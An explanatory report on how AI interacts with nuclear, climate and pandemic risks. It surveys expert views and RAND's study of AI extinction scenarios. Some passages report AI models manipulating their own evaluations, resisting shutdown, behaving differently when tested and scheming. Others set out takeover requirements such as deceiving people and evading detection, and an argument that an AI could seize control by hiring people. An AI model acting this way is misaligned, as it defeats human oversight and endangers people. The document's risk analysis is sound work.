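# How AI could worsen or reduce the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics

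## Three older dangers and what AI changes

Climate change, nuclear war and pandemics could each kill people on a scale that no country could cope with alone. All three threatened humanity before anyone built advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they will continue to do so as companies and governments develop and use it. AI could make these dangers worse or smaller, and it could link them so that a crisis in one sets off another. The medium term, from now to about 2050, matters most here because AI and the older dangers will certainly overlap in that period. Some estimates run to 2100, mainly because climate scientists project warming to the end of the century.

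### What the terms mean

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A *global catastrophe* is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not the survivors recover. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), a report by the Swedish organisation Global Challenges Foundation, uses a looser definition that includes anything that could put much of the world's population in mortal danger, on more than one continent. Forecasters need a threshold they can score predictions against, and they often use the death of 10% of people within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths.

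A disaster can go far past that line without being existential. Suppose a nuclear war and the famine after it killed five billion people. Roughly three billion would survive, about as many as were alive in 1960. It would be the worst disaster in history, but it would count as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors later died out too, or if they and their descendants could never rebuild. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), a study of public opinion, gives the usual reason for treating extinction separately, which is that it would end humanity's achievements, its culture and its future potential. People disagree about how much weight that distinction deserves.

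A *risk factor* makes a catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one itself. The standard example is hostility between great powers, which raises the chance of nuclear war and makes it harder for states to share vaccines or agree on emissions. Severe climate change could be both a catastrophe and a risk factor, since it could push states towards war. Partly because of such links, some researchers study these dangers together. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in *BMJ Global Health*, describes a field that treats nuclear war, pandemics, rapid climate change, advanced AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes as a single class of problems.

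### Where the three dangers stand in late 2026

A nuclear explosion kills at once by blast, heat and fire, and over the following weeks by radiation. In a large war, most of the deaths could come later and far away. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. The resulting cooling, called nuclear winter, would shrink harvests and could bring famine to countries that had not been attacked. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were already deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still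 falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads; the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 in a year. China's arsenal rose from around 600 to about 620. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads for them.

No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty lapsed in February 2026, which left the two countries without caps for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia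 and the United States met in Shenzhen, agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association, which campaigns for disarmament, pointed out in its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three states, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 with no tangible results on disarmament, and that no negotiations are under way. President Xi did not repeat China's usual refusal to discuss arms control until the other two make deep cuts. That omission may matter more than the statement, though it is not yet a change of policy.

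Climate change kills more slowly and in more scattered ways, through heatwaves, floods, storms, drought, failed harvests and diseases that thrive in warmer conditions. The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries carry out their latest pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A month later the research initiative Climate Action Tracker put the figures at 2.7°C and 2.6°C, in fairly good agreement with the UN, according to LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*. Lower figures, of about 2°C, depend on governments also meeting their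 net-zero targets, which are promises to cut overall emissions to zero.

Warming will now exceed 1.5°C, the goal states set in the Paris Agreement of 2015, for at least some time. Even on the most favourable path in the UN programme's report, it would peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and then fall. That path requires emissions to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030, while current pledges would deliver 5% to 8%. Global emissions in 2025 were almost the same as in 2024, and the Mail & Guardian reported that the estimate is too uncertain to tell whether they have peaked. Every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming. The response of ice sheets, frozen ground and ocean currents is much harder to quantify, but each further fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible damage to them.

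A pandemic kills when a pathogen spreads between people faster than health services can detect it, contain it and treat the sick. The pathogen may cross from animals or escape from a laboratory, or someone may make or release it on purpose. COVID-19 prompted many reforms, but in May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up in 2018, concluded that the world is not safer. Its announcement, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), reports that COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach poorer countries, while vaccines for mpox, a later and much smaller emergency, took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries. Development aid has fallen to levels last seen in 2009, and the board closes at the end of 2026 without a permanent successor.

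In May 2025 states adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as the first of its kind and legally binding. Countries cannot consider signing and ratifying it until they finish an annex on how they should share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they should get in return. Wealthier countries want users of the sequences to remain anonymous. The objection is that poorer countries would then hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines that companies make from it, as the Hindustan Times explained in *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. In November 2026 countries were aiming to finish the annex by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026).

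### What current AI systems can do

Most of the AI that matters here consists of large language models and the software that companies build around them. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The strongest models of late 2026 can reason through scientific problems that once needed a specialist. They also work as agents. Given a goal, they plan the steps, search the literature, write and run programs, and check the results, working for hours with little supervision. One person can therefore direct biology or energy research that used to take a team.

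Military analysis is a more specialised use. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, several countries already have decision support systems on the battlefield, which sort through intelligence and sensor data and help commanders choose what to do. The US defence establishment now openly acknowledges its growing use of AI for decisions. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, sees this change as part of a wider contest to control the conditions in which an opponent has to decide. Officers often cannot tell how a decision support system reached its output, which makes it hard to know when to trust it.

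### How AI inherits the older dangers

To say that AI "inherits" a danger is shorthand, and it can mean three different things.

Most directly, people give AI tasks inside the systems that have developed around these dangers. The clearest case is nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on and order nuclear use. Most of the detail is secret, but Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many of these systems. Analysts assume that it mostly does support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and monitoring forces, and that it has no role in targeting or launch authority, but outsiders have little means of checking this. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the entry of AI into nuclear command the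 most serious long-term risk of military AI. Her judgement concerns where the practice may lead, so it is compatible with AI having only a modest role today. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, consider the AI systems increasingly used in an earlier decision, whether to go to war at all.

AI is also taking over parts of civilian jobs that could go wrong even without it. Biologists use it in laboratories that handle pathogens, and health agencies hope to use it to spot outbreaks. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board saw real promise in AI for monitoring, but warned that without safeguards it could weaken health security. Power grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, so some of the work of cutting emissions and maintaining power during heatwaves already involves AI.

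Language models also learn about these dangers from their training text, which includes large amounts of deterrence theory, histories of nuclear crises, virology papers, climate science, and novels in which a machine starts the final war. The technical material gives a model knowledge that can help a vaccine designer or a poisoner. The rest contains habits of thought, such as ideas about when a threatened state should strike first. Only experiments can show whether a model absorbs those habits and whether they would affect its advice in a crisis.

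In the third sense, AI inherits the political setting. China and the United States are the leading developers of AI. They also have two of the three largest nuclear arsenals and the two highest national totals of greenhouse gas emissions, so the AI race, the competition to build the most capable systems first, is between the states whose cooperation is most needed to reduce the older dangers. Their present cooperation is mixed, since the Shenzhen statement that promised talks on nuclear risk also announced joint plans to produce more petroleum products, as the Arms Control Association noted. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that states have already begun to bring AI into their military postures, diplomacy and decision-making. Rivalry gives each state a reason to hurry, and the Global Challenges Foundation warns that states may therefore deploy military systems before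 testing them properly.

An AI system can inherit a danger without making it larger. For example, a program might help officers check radar and satellite data for signs of a missile attack. If it makes the same mistakes at the same rate as the officers did, the danger stays the same. If it produces more false alarms, or makes leaders think they can decide in less time, it *compounds* the danger. If it identifies a false alarm that a tired officer would have believed, it *reduces* the danger. The same program may have all of these effects in different circumstances. The fair comparison is with the danger that already existed without the program.

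In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy organisation, distinguishes threat, vulnerability and consequence, which roughly mean who or what could cause harm, how exposed people are, and how bad the result would be. AI could raise one of these while lowering another. For example, better biological tools might let more people do dangerous work and also shorten the wait for a vaccine. The net effect would then depend on which came first and who had access to it.

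People hold four main views on how AI policy should weigh these dangers. On the force-multiplier view, AI is dangerous chiefly through weapons and diseases that already exist. FAS leans this way, arguing that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. On the loss-of-control view, the gravest danger is AI itself, because systems might act against human wishes when people can no longer correct or stop them. People who hold the remedy view expect AI to help end the older dangers, and they take into account the harm of going without it. On the distraction view, talk of AI catastrophe and hopes of AI rescue both draw money and attention away from measures that would work now. The views can overlap, and evidence can at least narrow the disagreements over how large the older dangers are on their own, what AI adds to or takes from each, whether the AI race makes war between great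 powers more likely, how easily one disaster could set off another, whether delaying advanced AI would raise or lower the total danger, and how far policy can change any of this.

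## Is AI dangerous through existing weapons and diseases, or in itself?

People who hold the force-multiplier view and people who hold the loss-of-control view both think AI could contribute to billions of deaths, but they disagree about who would cause them. On the force-multiplier view, a government, an army or a terrorist group would use AI to do something people could already do, only faster or with less skill required. On the loss-of-control view, an AI system would cause the deaths while pursuing an aim that nobody meant to give it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the same division among experts over whether the danger is people turning very powerful AI into a weapon or losing control of it.

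### AI as a multiplier of existing threats

FAS builds its analysis on a formula that US intelligence and homeland security agencies commonly use:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

FAS treats threat as what actors intend multiplied by what they are able to do. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in machines, institutions and human judgement, and consequence depends on both the first event and how people react to it.

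Because the terms multiply, reducing any one of them to near zero removes most of the risk. Vaccination did this for polio. The virus still exists, but so few people can catch it that it no longer threatens the world as it once did. If AI raised each of the three terms by a quarter, the risk would almost double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95). If it doubled the threat but halved the vulnerability, the risk would not change.

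AI could raise all three terms at once in a missile-warning system. Suppose a nuclear-armed state has AI combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and advise officers on whether an attack has begun. An enemy, or a third party that wants to start a war between two others, can now try to deceive the program as well as the officers, by feeding it false signals or tampering with its training data. AI also makes convincing false data cheaper to produce, so more people could attempt this. The threat grows because these people become more capable, even though their intentions haven't changed.

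AI warning programs make a state's own command centre more vulnerable. Officers under time pressure may defer to a program because it seems objective, even when they cannot trace why it raised an alarm, a habit known as automation bias. Testing helps less than it would in other fields, because there are hardly any real cases of AI advising on a nuclear crisis and a simulated enemy does only what its designers imagined.

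An error would also have worse consequences. If the analysis arrives in seconds, leaders may feel they have to decide almost as quickly, with less time to consult or check. They may then order a strike they cannot take back, and the other side will respond without knowing that a faulty program caused it. A false alarm that officers might once have cleared up among themselves could then start a war. There are too few real cases to say how often such a system would fail in this way.

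FAS warns against treating the formula as a law of nature. Attackers adapt when defenders close a gap, and one disaster can create motives for the next, so a change in one of the three terms can change the others. The formula is therefore a poor way to calculate a probability, but still a good way to look for places to intervene. During the Cold War, for example, hotlines reduced the two sides' vulnerability to misunderstanding, and treaties limiting warheads were meant to reduce the consequences of a war, even though the hostility continued.

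FAS finds that AI has so far lowered the skill that known kinds of harm require, sped up the steps of an attack and connected software more tightly to physical machinery, but has not created entirely new kinds of harm. The misuse that companies report fits this finding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that would have made a known virus progressively more harmful. Such requests are hard to judge because the same work could have led to better vaccines. The case is evidence that people try to use AI for dangerous biology, but not that they would have succeeded with its help or failed without it.

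People who hold this view often assume that AI resembles earlier technologies. FAS describes a "normal technology" camp, whose members compare AI to electricity, which raised productivity only after factories had reorganised around it. If AI likewise acts mainly through the armies, laboratories and companies that adopt it, the danger should appear there, and the people who run them can do something about it.

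### AI as a danger in itself

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement did not explain how AI would cause extinction, so people who feared an AI-designed disease and people who feared a rogue machine could both sign it.

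The argument that AI is dangerous in itself starts with how developers train it. They cannot write down everything they want, so they reward something they can measure, such as answers that human raters like. A system can then learn to score well in ways its developers never wanted. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one that plans far ahead would, the argument goes, have reason to gather money and computing power, keep running and avoid correction, because these help with almost any ambitious goal. Researchers call them convergent instrumental goals. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. People die because they are in the way, though the system bears them no ill will.

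Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider AI systems with the wrong aims, but also routes to catastrophe that need no hostile machine, such as harmful human use, failures inside organisations and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. They distinguish three outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over the future. Disempowerment could come gradually, as people hand over one decision after another. It matters a great deal to the loss-of-control view because an AI could cause it without killing everyone.

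They express the underlying worry as a gap, *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), where *C*(AI) is what AI systems can do that has serious effects, and *C*(control) is the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. The two have no common unit, so the equation is a way of organising questions, much like FAS's formula. A widening gap need not be dangerous if control started well ahead of capability, and a gap may already be unsafe even if it stays constant.

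Direct evidence that AI is dangerous in itself is limited. FAS reports that in controlled tests, models with broad goals have sometimes manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that the experimenters built artificial situations that invited this behaviour, and they rightly add that a model that can misbehave under special conditions may not tend to do so in ordinary use. But some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

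Defenders of the loss-of-control view have nevertheless become more outspoken. In September 2026 Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill off humanity within the next decade. Axios reported that one of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". Coxon, who resigned because he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, admitted that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a smaller but more specific danger, that large numbers of AI agents working together might within months be able to seize control of the internet and do billions of dollars' worth of damage. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI council on frontier risks, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments were science fiction and helped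 the companies recruit.

Amodei's scenario falls far short of extinction. For comparison, FAS cites two things that copied themselves beyond anyone's control: the NotPetya malware of 2017, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and COVID-19, which cost the world economy more than $10 trillion. Neither was intelligent or came close to ending humanity. An AI that could both copy itself and plan might do far worse, but the people who predict extinction still have to show how much worse.

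Both views fit within FAS's formula. Usually the threat comes from outside and exploits a vulnerability. But if faulty training leaves an AI system with the wrong aims, and its owners then give it passwords, memory and control of important software, the vulnerability itself has produced the threat. FAS compares such a system to a disloyal employee, who is dangerous because of the access they already have. Defences against outsiders are little help here, but limits on what any insider can do alone would help.

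### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, and considered only whether an AI could cause it, setting aside whether it would try. The study therefore combines the two views, since it imagines an AI that aims to kill everyone and examines whether dangers people already know about would be enough for it to succeed.

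The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The team also judged that existing safeguards currently prevent AI from causing any use of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times, though this could change if states brought AI into launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. The finding about survivors is more robust, because it depends mainly on how many people there are and how widely they are spread.

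Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off, while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

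The third scenario was deliberate warming. Ordinary climate change, even if AI sped it up, would leave some places habitable, but deliberately heating the planet with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide might not. The team called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, but they could not see clearly what AI would contribute to it.

To cause extinction in any of these ways, the team concluded, an AI would need:

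- the aim of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

An AI without all four would fail, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make systems more autonomous, and have seen a capacity for scheming in some of them. The team also noted that an attacker might combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be more exposed to the next natural disaster.

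### Would an AI have to kill everyone quickly?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to inform public debate about such dangers, thinks RAND's approach misses the main problem. It argues that a future AI could use methods other than the three RAND's researchers examined in 2025. The AI could also win without killing everyone, as conquerors usually do. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of nine million surrendered, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI had that kind of power over humanity, the Observatory says, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

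If that is right, RAND's list of requirements becomes much shorter. An AI in control would no longer need to hide, and it could keep people maintaining its power supply until machines could take over. It would not need to aim at extinction either, since it might seize control for some other purpose and let people die out later as a side effect. But it would still need a way to act in the physical world. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, so the comparison needs something to take the army's place. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people. The argument also depends on people being unable to regain control. The Netherlands was free again after five years, but only because foreign armies came to help, and humanity would have no such allies.

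RAND's narrow question is still defensible. The signatories in 2023 chose the word "extinction", and a claim that strong needs some account of how the last survivors would die. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that evidence for one step, such as an AI escaping oversight, is not evidence for the whole path to extinction, because people might intervene, adapt or recover at each later step. The narrow question also made it possible to disprove the hypothesis, and the case of deliberate warming arguably disproved it.

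The broader claim, that a far more intelligent system would find some way to take over the world, is much harder to test. Its defenders often compare this to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed scenario as proof of safety. But people know what grandmasters can do from thousands of recorded games, and there is no such record of superintelligent machines attempting a takeover.

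RAND's findings are therefore stronger evidence against sudden extinction by known weapons than against a lasting loss of control. Other RAND researchers take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

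### Guarding the weapons or restraining the AI

If AI is dangerous mainly through weapons and diseases, the best place for safeguards is around arsenals and laboratories. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent warming gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, and they don't require predicting how capable AI will become. FAS would add layers of protection around the AI as well. Vermeer also supports research on AI safety but opposes shutting down AI development. He argues that people value its benefits highly and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. His three scenarios cannot settle this judgement about how much risk is worth taking.

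If the main danger is AI itself, guarding known weapons leaves every other route to catastrophe open. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep today's safe applications. The risks they list include misuse, instability between states and AI systems with the wrong aims. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several possible courses, including what would make each workable and what a successful outcome would look like. A halt would also deny new capabilities to human attackers, but it would leave existing warheads in place and existing models in use.

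Some precautions make sense on both views, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and limiting what any one program or employee can do alone in a laboratory. People on the two sides would disagree most about a powerful new model that passes every test for misuse and has no access to weapons. Those worried only about misuse could reasonably let the developer release it, but those worried about loss of control would want to know whether it passed because it was safe or because it detected that it was being tested. They might also want developers to stop work on stronger models until researchers could tell the difference.

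## Is AI a remedy for the older dangers, or a distraction from them?

If a developer withholds a powerful model, the world loses whatever good the model might have done. People who see AI as a remedy for the older dangers think that loss could be very large. Those who see it as a distraction reply that governments already know many of the measures that would reduce these dangers, and that hopes for AI are no reason to delay those measures.

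### The case for AI as protection

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the most ambitious version of the remedy view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's main claim is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, enough to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or read DNA, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing technique,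 but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent holds back these discoveries and that AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. He doubts that AI could fit the same progress into one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

He also notes that scientists often failed to support promising work for years, including the research behind mRNA vaccines. More intelligence would not necessarily have changed that. His forecast covers natural disease, so it leaves open how well AI would protect people against a pathogen designed to evade vaccines.

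Amodei expects AI-assisted research to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat enough to make cutting emissions far cheaper and less disruptive. He is much less hopeful about war. He sees no strong reason why AI should favour peace, since it can help either side in a conflict, and he wants democracies to use a lead in AI to gain military superiority. That plan is meant to win a contest between great powers, but pursuing it might make the contest more dangerous.

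Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is warier of concentrated power. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he wants people to speed up technologies that are better for defence than for attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He calls this approach d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It is a form of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first.

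Buterin imagines a new virus that threatens a city in 2042. A day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and they expect open instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. Air filters are already slowing the spread. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. That is enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak dies out within two months. AI plays a small part, mainly as a personal assistant that steers a vulnerable user towards well-ventilated restaurants. Most of the protection comes from equipment that people would have to buy, install and use.

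Medicines and air filters do little about distrust between states. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by researchers who consider rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk, also proposes tools to address that distrust. Forecasting programs could give leaders earlier warning of a crisis. Negotiation programs could search for a deal that suits both sides while keeping each side's information confidential. An AI arms inspector might check a state's compliance with a treaty without revealing the state's military secrets. Forethought acknowledges that such tools could also help a small group seize power, or help a state extort others by making its threats more credible. Its researchers think that developing a protective tool even a few months sooner could matter if the tool then arrived before the danger it guards against.

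### From inventing a protection to using it

*Why They Disagree*, a 2025 study of opinions about AI risk, breaks people's arguments into chains of premises. *Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes to five speakers the claim that superintelligent AI would solve humanity's existential threats. In outline, they reason that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change threaten humanity, that advanced AI could identify and neutralise such threats, and that it could help people with problems beyond their present abilities. That chain leaves out whether anyone would use the solution. A complete argument needs at least four premises:

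1. The older dangers persist partly because people lack knowledge or technology.
2. AI can supply what is missing early enough to matter.
3. Governments, companies and ordinary people will pay for the result, trust it and use it where the danger is greatest.
4. Developing AI that capable does not create more danger than it removes.

The first premise is true of many diseases and partly true of climate change, since some industries still lack a cheap way to cut emissions. It is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because states choose to keep their arsenals and could go on doing so whatever anyone invented. Better inspection could help if two states wanted a treaty and lacked only a way to verify it, but Russia and the United States have had inspection methods for decades and still let their last treaty lapse.

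The third premise is doubtful even for medicine, as the slow delivery of mpox vaccines to poorer countries showed. Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fears can greatly limit the effect of a technology that works well, and gives nuclear power as an example. But he argues that medicines have a better record than most inventions, and that organised campaigns eliminated smallpox. AI could plan such campaigns and invent things that are easier to distribute, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once. Even so, he guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. That would be very fast by historical standards, but a pandemic can spread around the world in months.

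Buterin tries to make this step smaller by favouring tools that people can adopt without waiting for a central authority. He distrusts such authorities partly because the WHO was slow to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Forethought instead wants people to prepare institutions before the underlying AI is ready, by making the tools easy to use and building trust in them.

Someone can see AI as a remedy and still want a way to slow it down. For Buterin, the most compelling objection to his own ideas concerns the fourth premise. People could build defences first if strong AI were 50 years away, but if it is three years away, and superintelligence another three, they may also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin would begin with legal liability for harm that AI causes. If he became convinced that more was needed, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's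 available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

### What forecasters expect AI to deliver

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about AI's benefits. Panellists considered different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

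About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. US life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one. Rapid progress would also raise annual economic growth in advanced economies from about 2% over the past two decades to 5% in 2050. Growth in poorer countries would rise less, from 4.4% in 2025 to close to 6%. The panel expects life satisfaction to stay nearly flat however fast AI advances.

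These benefits are large, but the ones Amodei describes are much larger. On his timetable, if AI matched the best scientists by 2030, doctors would be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease by about 2040. The panel still expects three well-known diseases to kill half a million people a year a decade later. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, and blamed persistent deaths on weak health systems and poverty. Several others thought AI could reduce poverty, which would also help strengthen health systems.

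The tenth wave's questions concern ordinary mortality and prosperity. The ninth wave, which the institute published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), offers a rough test of whether experts expect AI to prevent catastrophes. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 15% chance that by 2100 some catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and a 10% chance that AI will cause one, which leaves about 5% for other causes. If progress is slow, experts give a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and attribute roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. This implies a total of about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes.

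If the experts thought AI would strongly protect against the older dangers, the remaining risk should be clearly smaller in the scenario with rapid AI progress. The subtraction is crude because it combines medians from separate questions and the categories overlap. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it. Still, the panel's numbers give little support to the hope that rapid AI progress would make other catastrophes much rarer.

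### The argument that AI is a distraction

The charge that talk of AI doomsday is a distraction dates back at least to the first chatbot boom. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday and discuss actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. The charge returned in September 2026, after Coxon left Anthropic. Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (2026), that he would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI doing so. His comparison covers an AI that escapes by itself, but not one that helps someone make the virus, which is what people on the force-multiplier side fear.

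James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, gave the same reporters a psychological explanation. People tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why many think flying is more dangerous than driving. Accident records show that they are wrong. No such records exist for advanced AI, so Hammitt's explanation could account for an exaggerated fear of it but can't establish that the fear is exaggerated.

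Other critics look at who benefits. Guerrero-Saade complained in the Los Angeles Times that doomsday stories help AI companies recruit, which is different from saying that they take money from other causes. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the industry has set the terms of the debate. His earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), calls these fears a distraction, but the neglected problems he means are AI's own. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), saying that each warning of extinction leads investors to put billions more into the companies, making them richer and more powerful.

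*The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (Prideaux, 2026) makes the clearest claim that AI draws attention away from an older danger. It contrasts predictions about AI with the measured record of climate change, which includes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars and, by one estimate, 96,893 deaths in a single year from just one of its effects. Prideaux traces a widely shared claim that AI experts saw a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade to a survey of 272 experts, in which a "catastrophic" outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. She objects that people see harm on that scale as apocalyptic when AI might cause it, but treat equal or greater harm from climate change as a matter for further debate.

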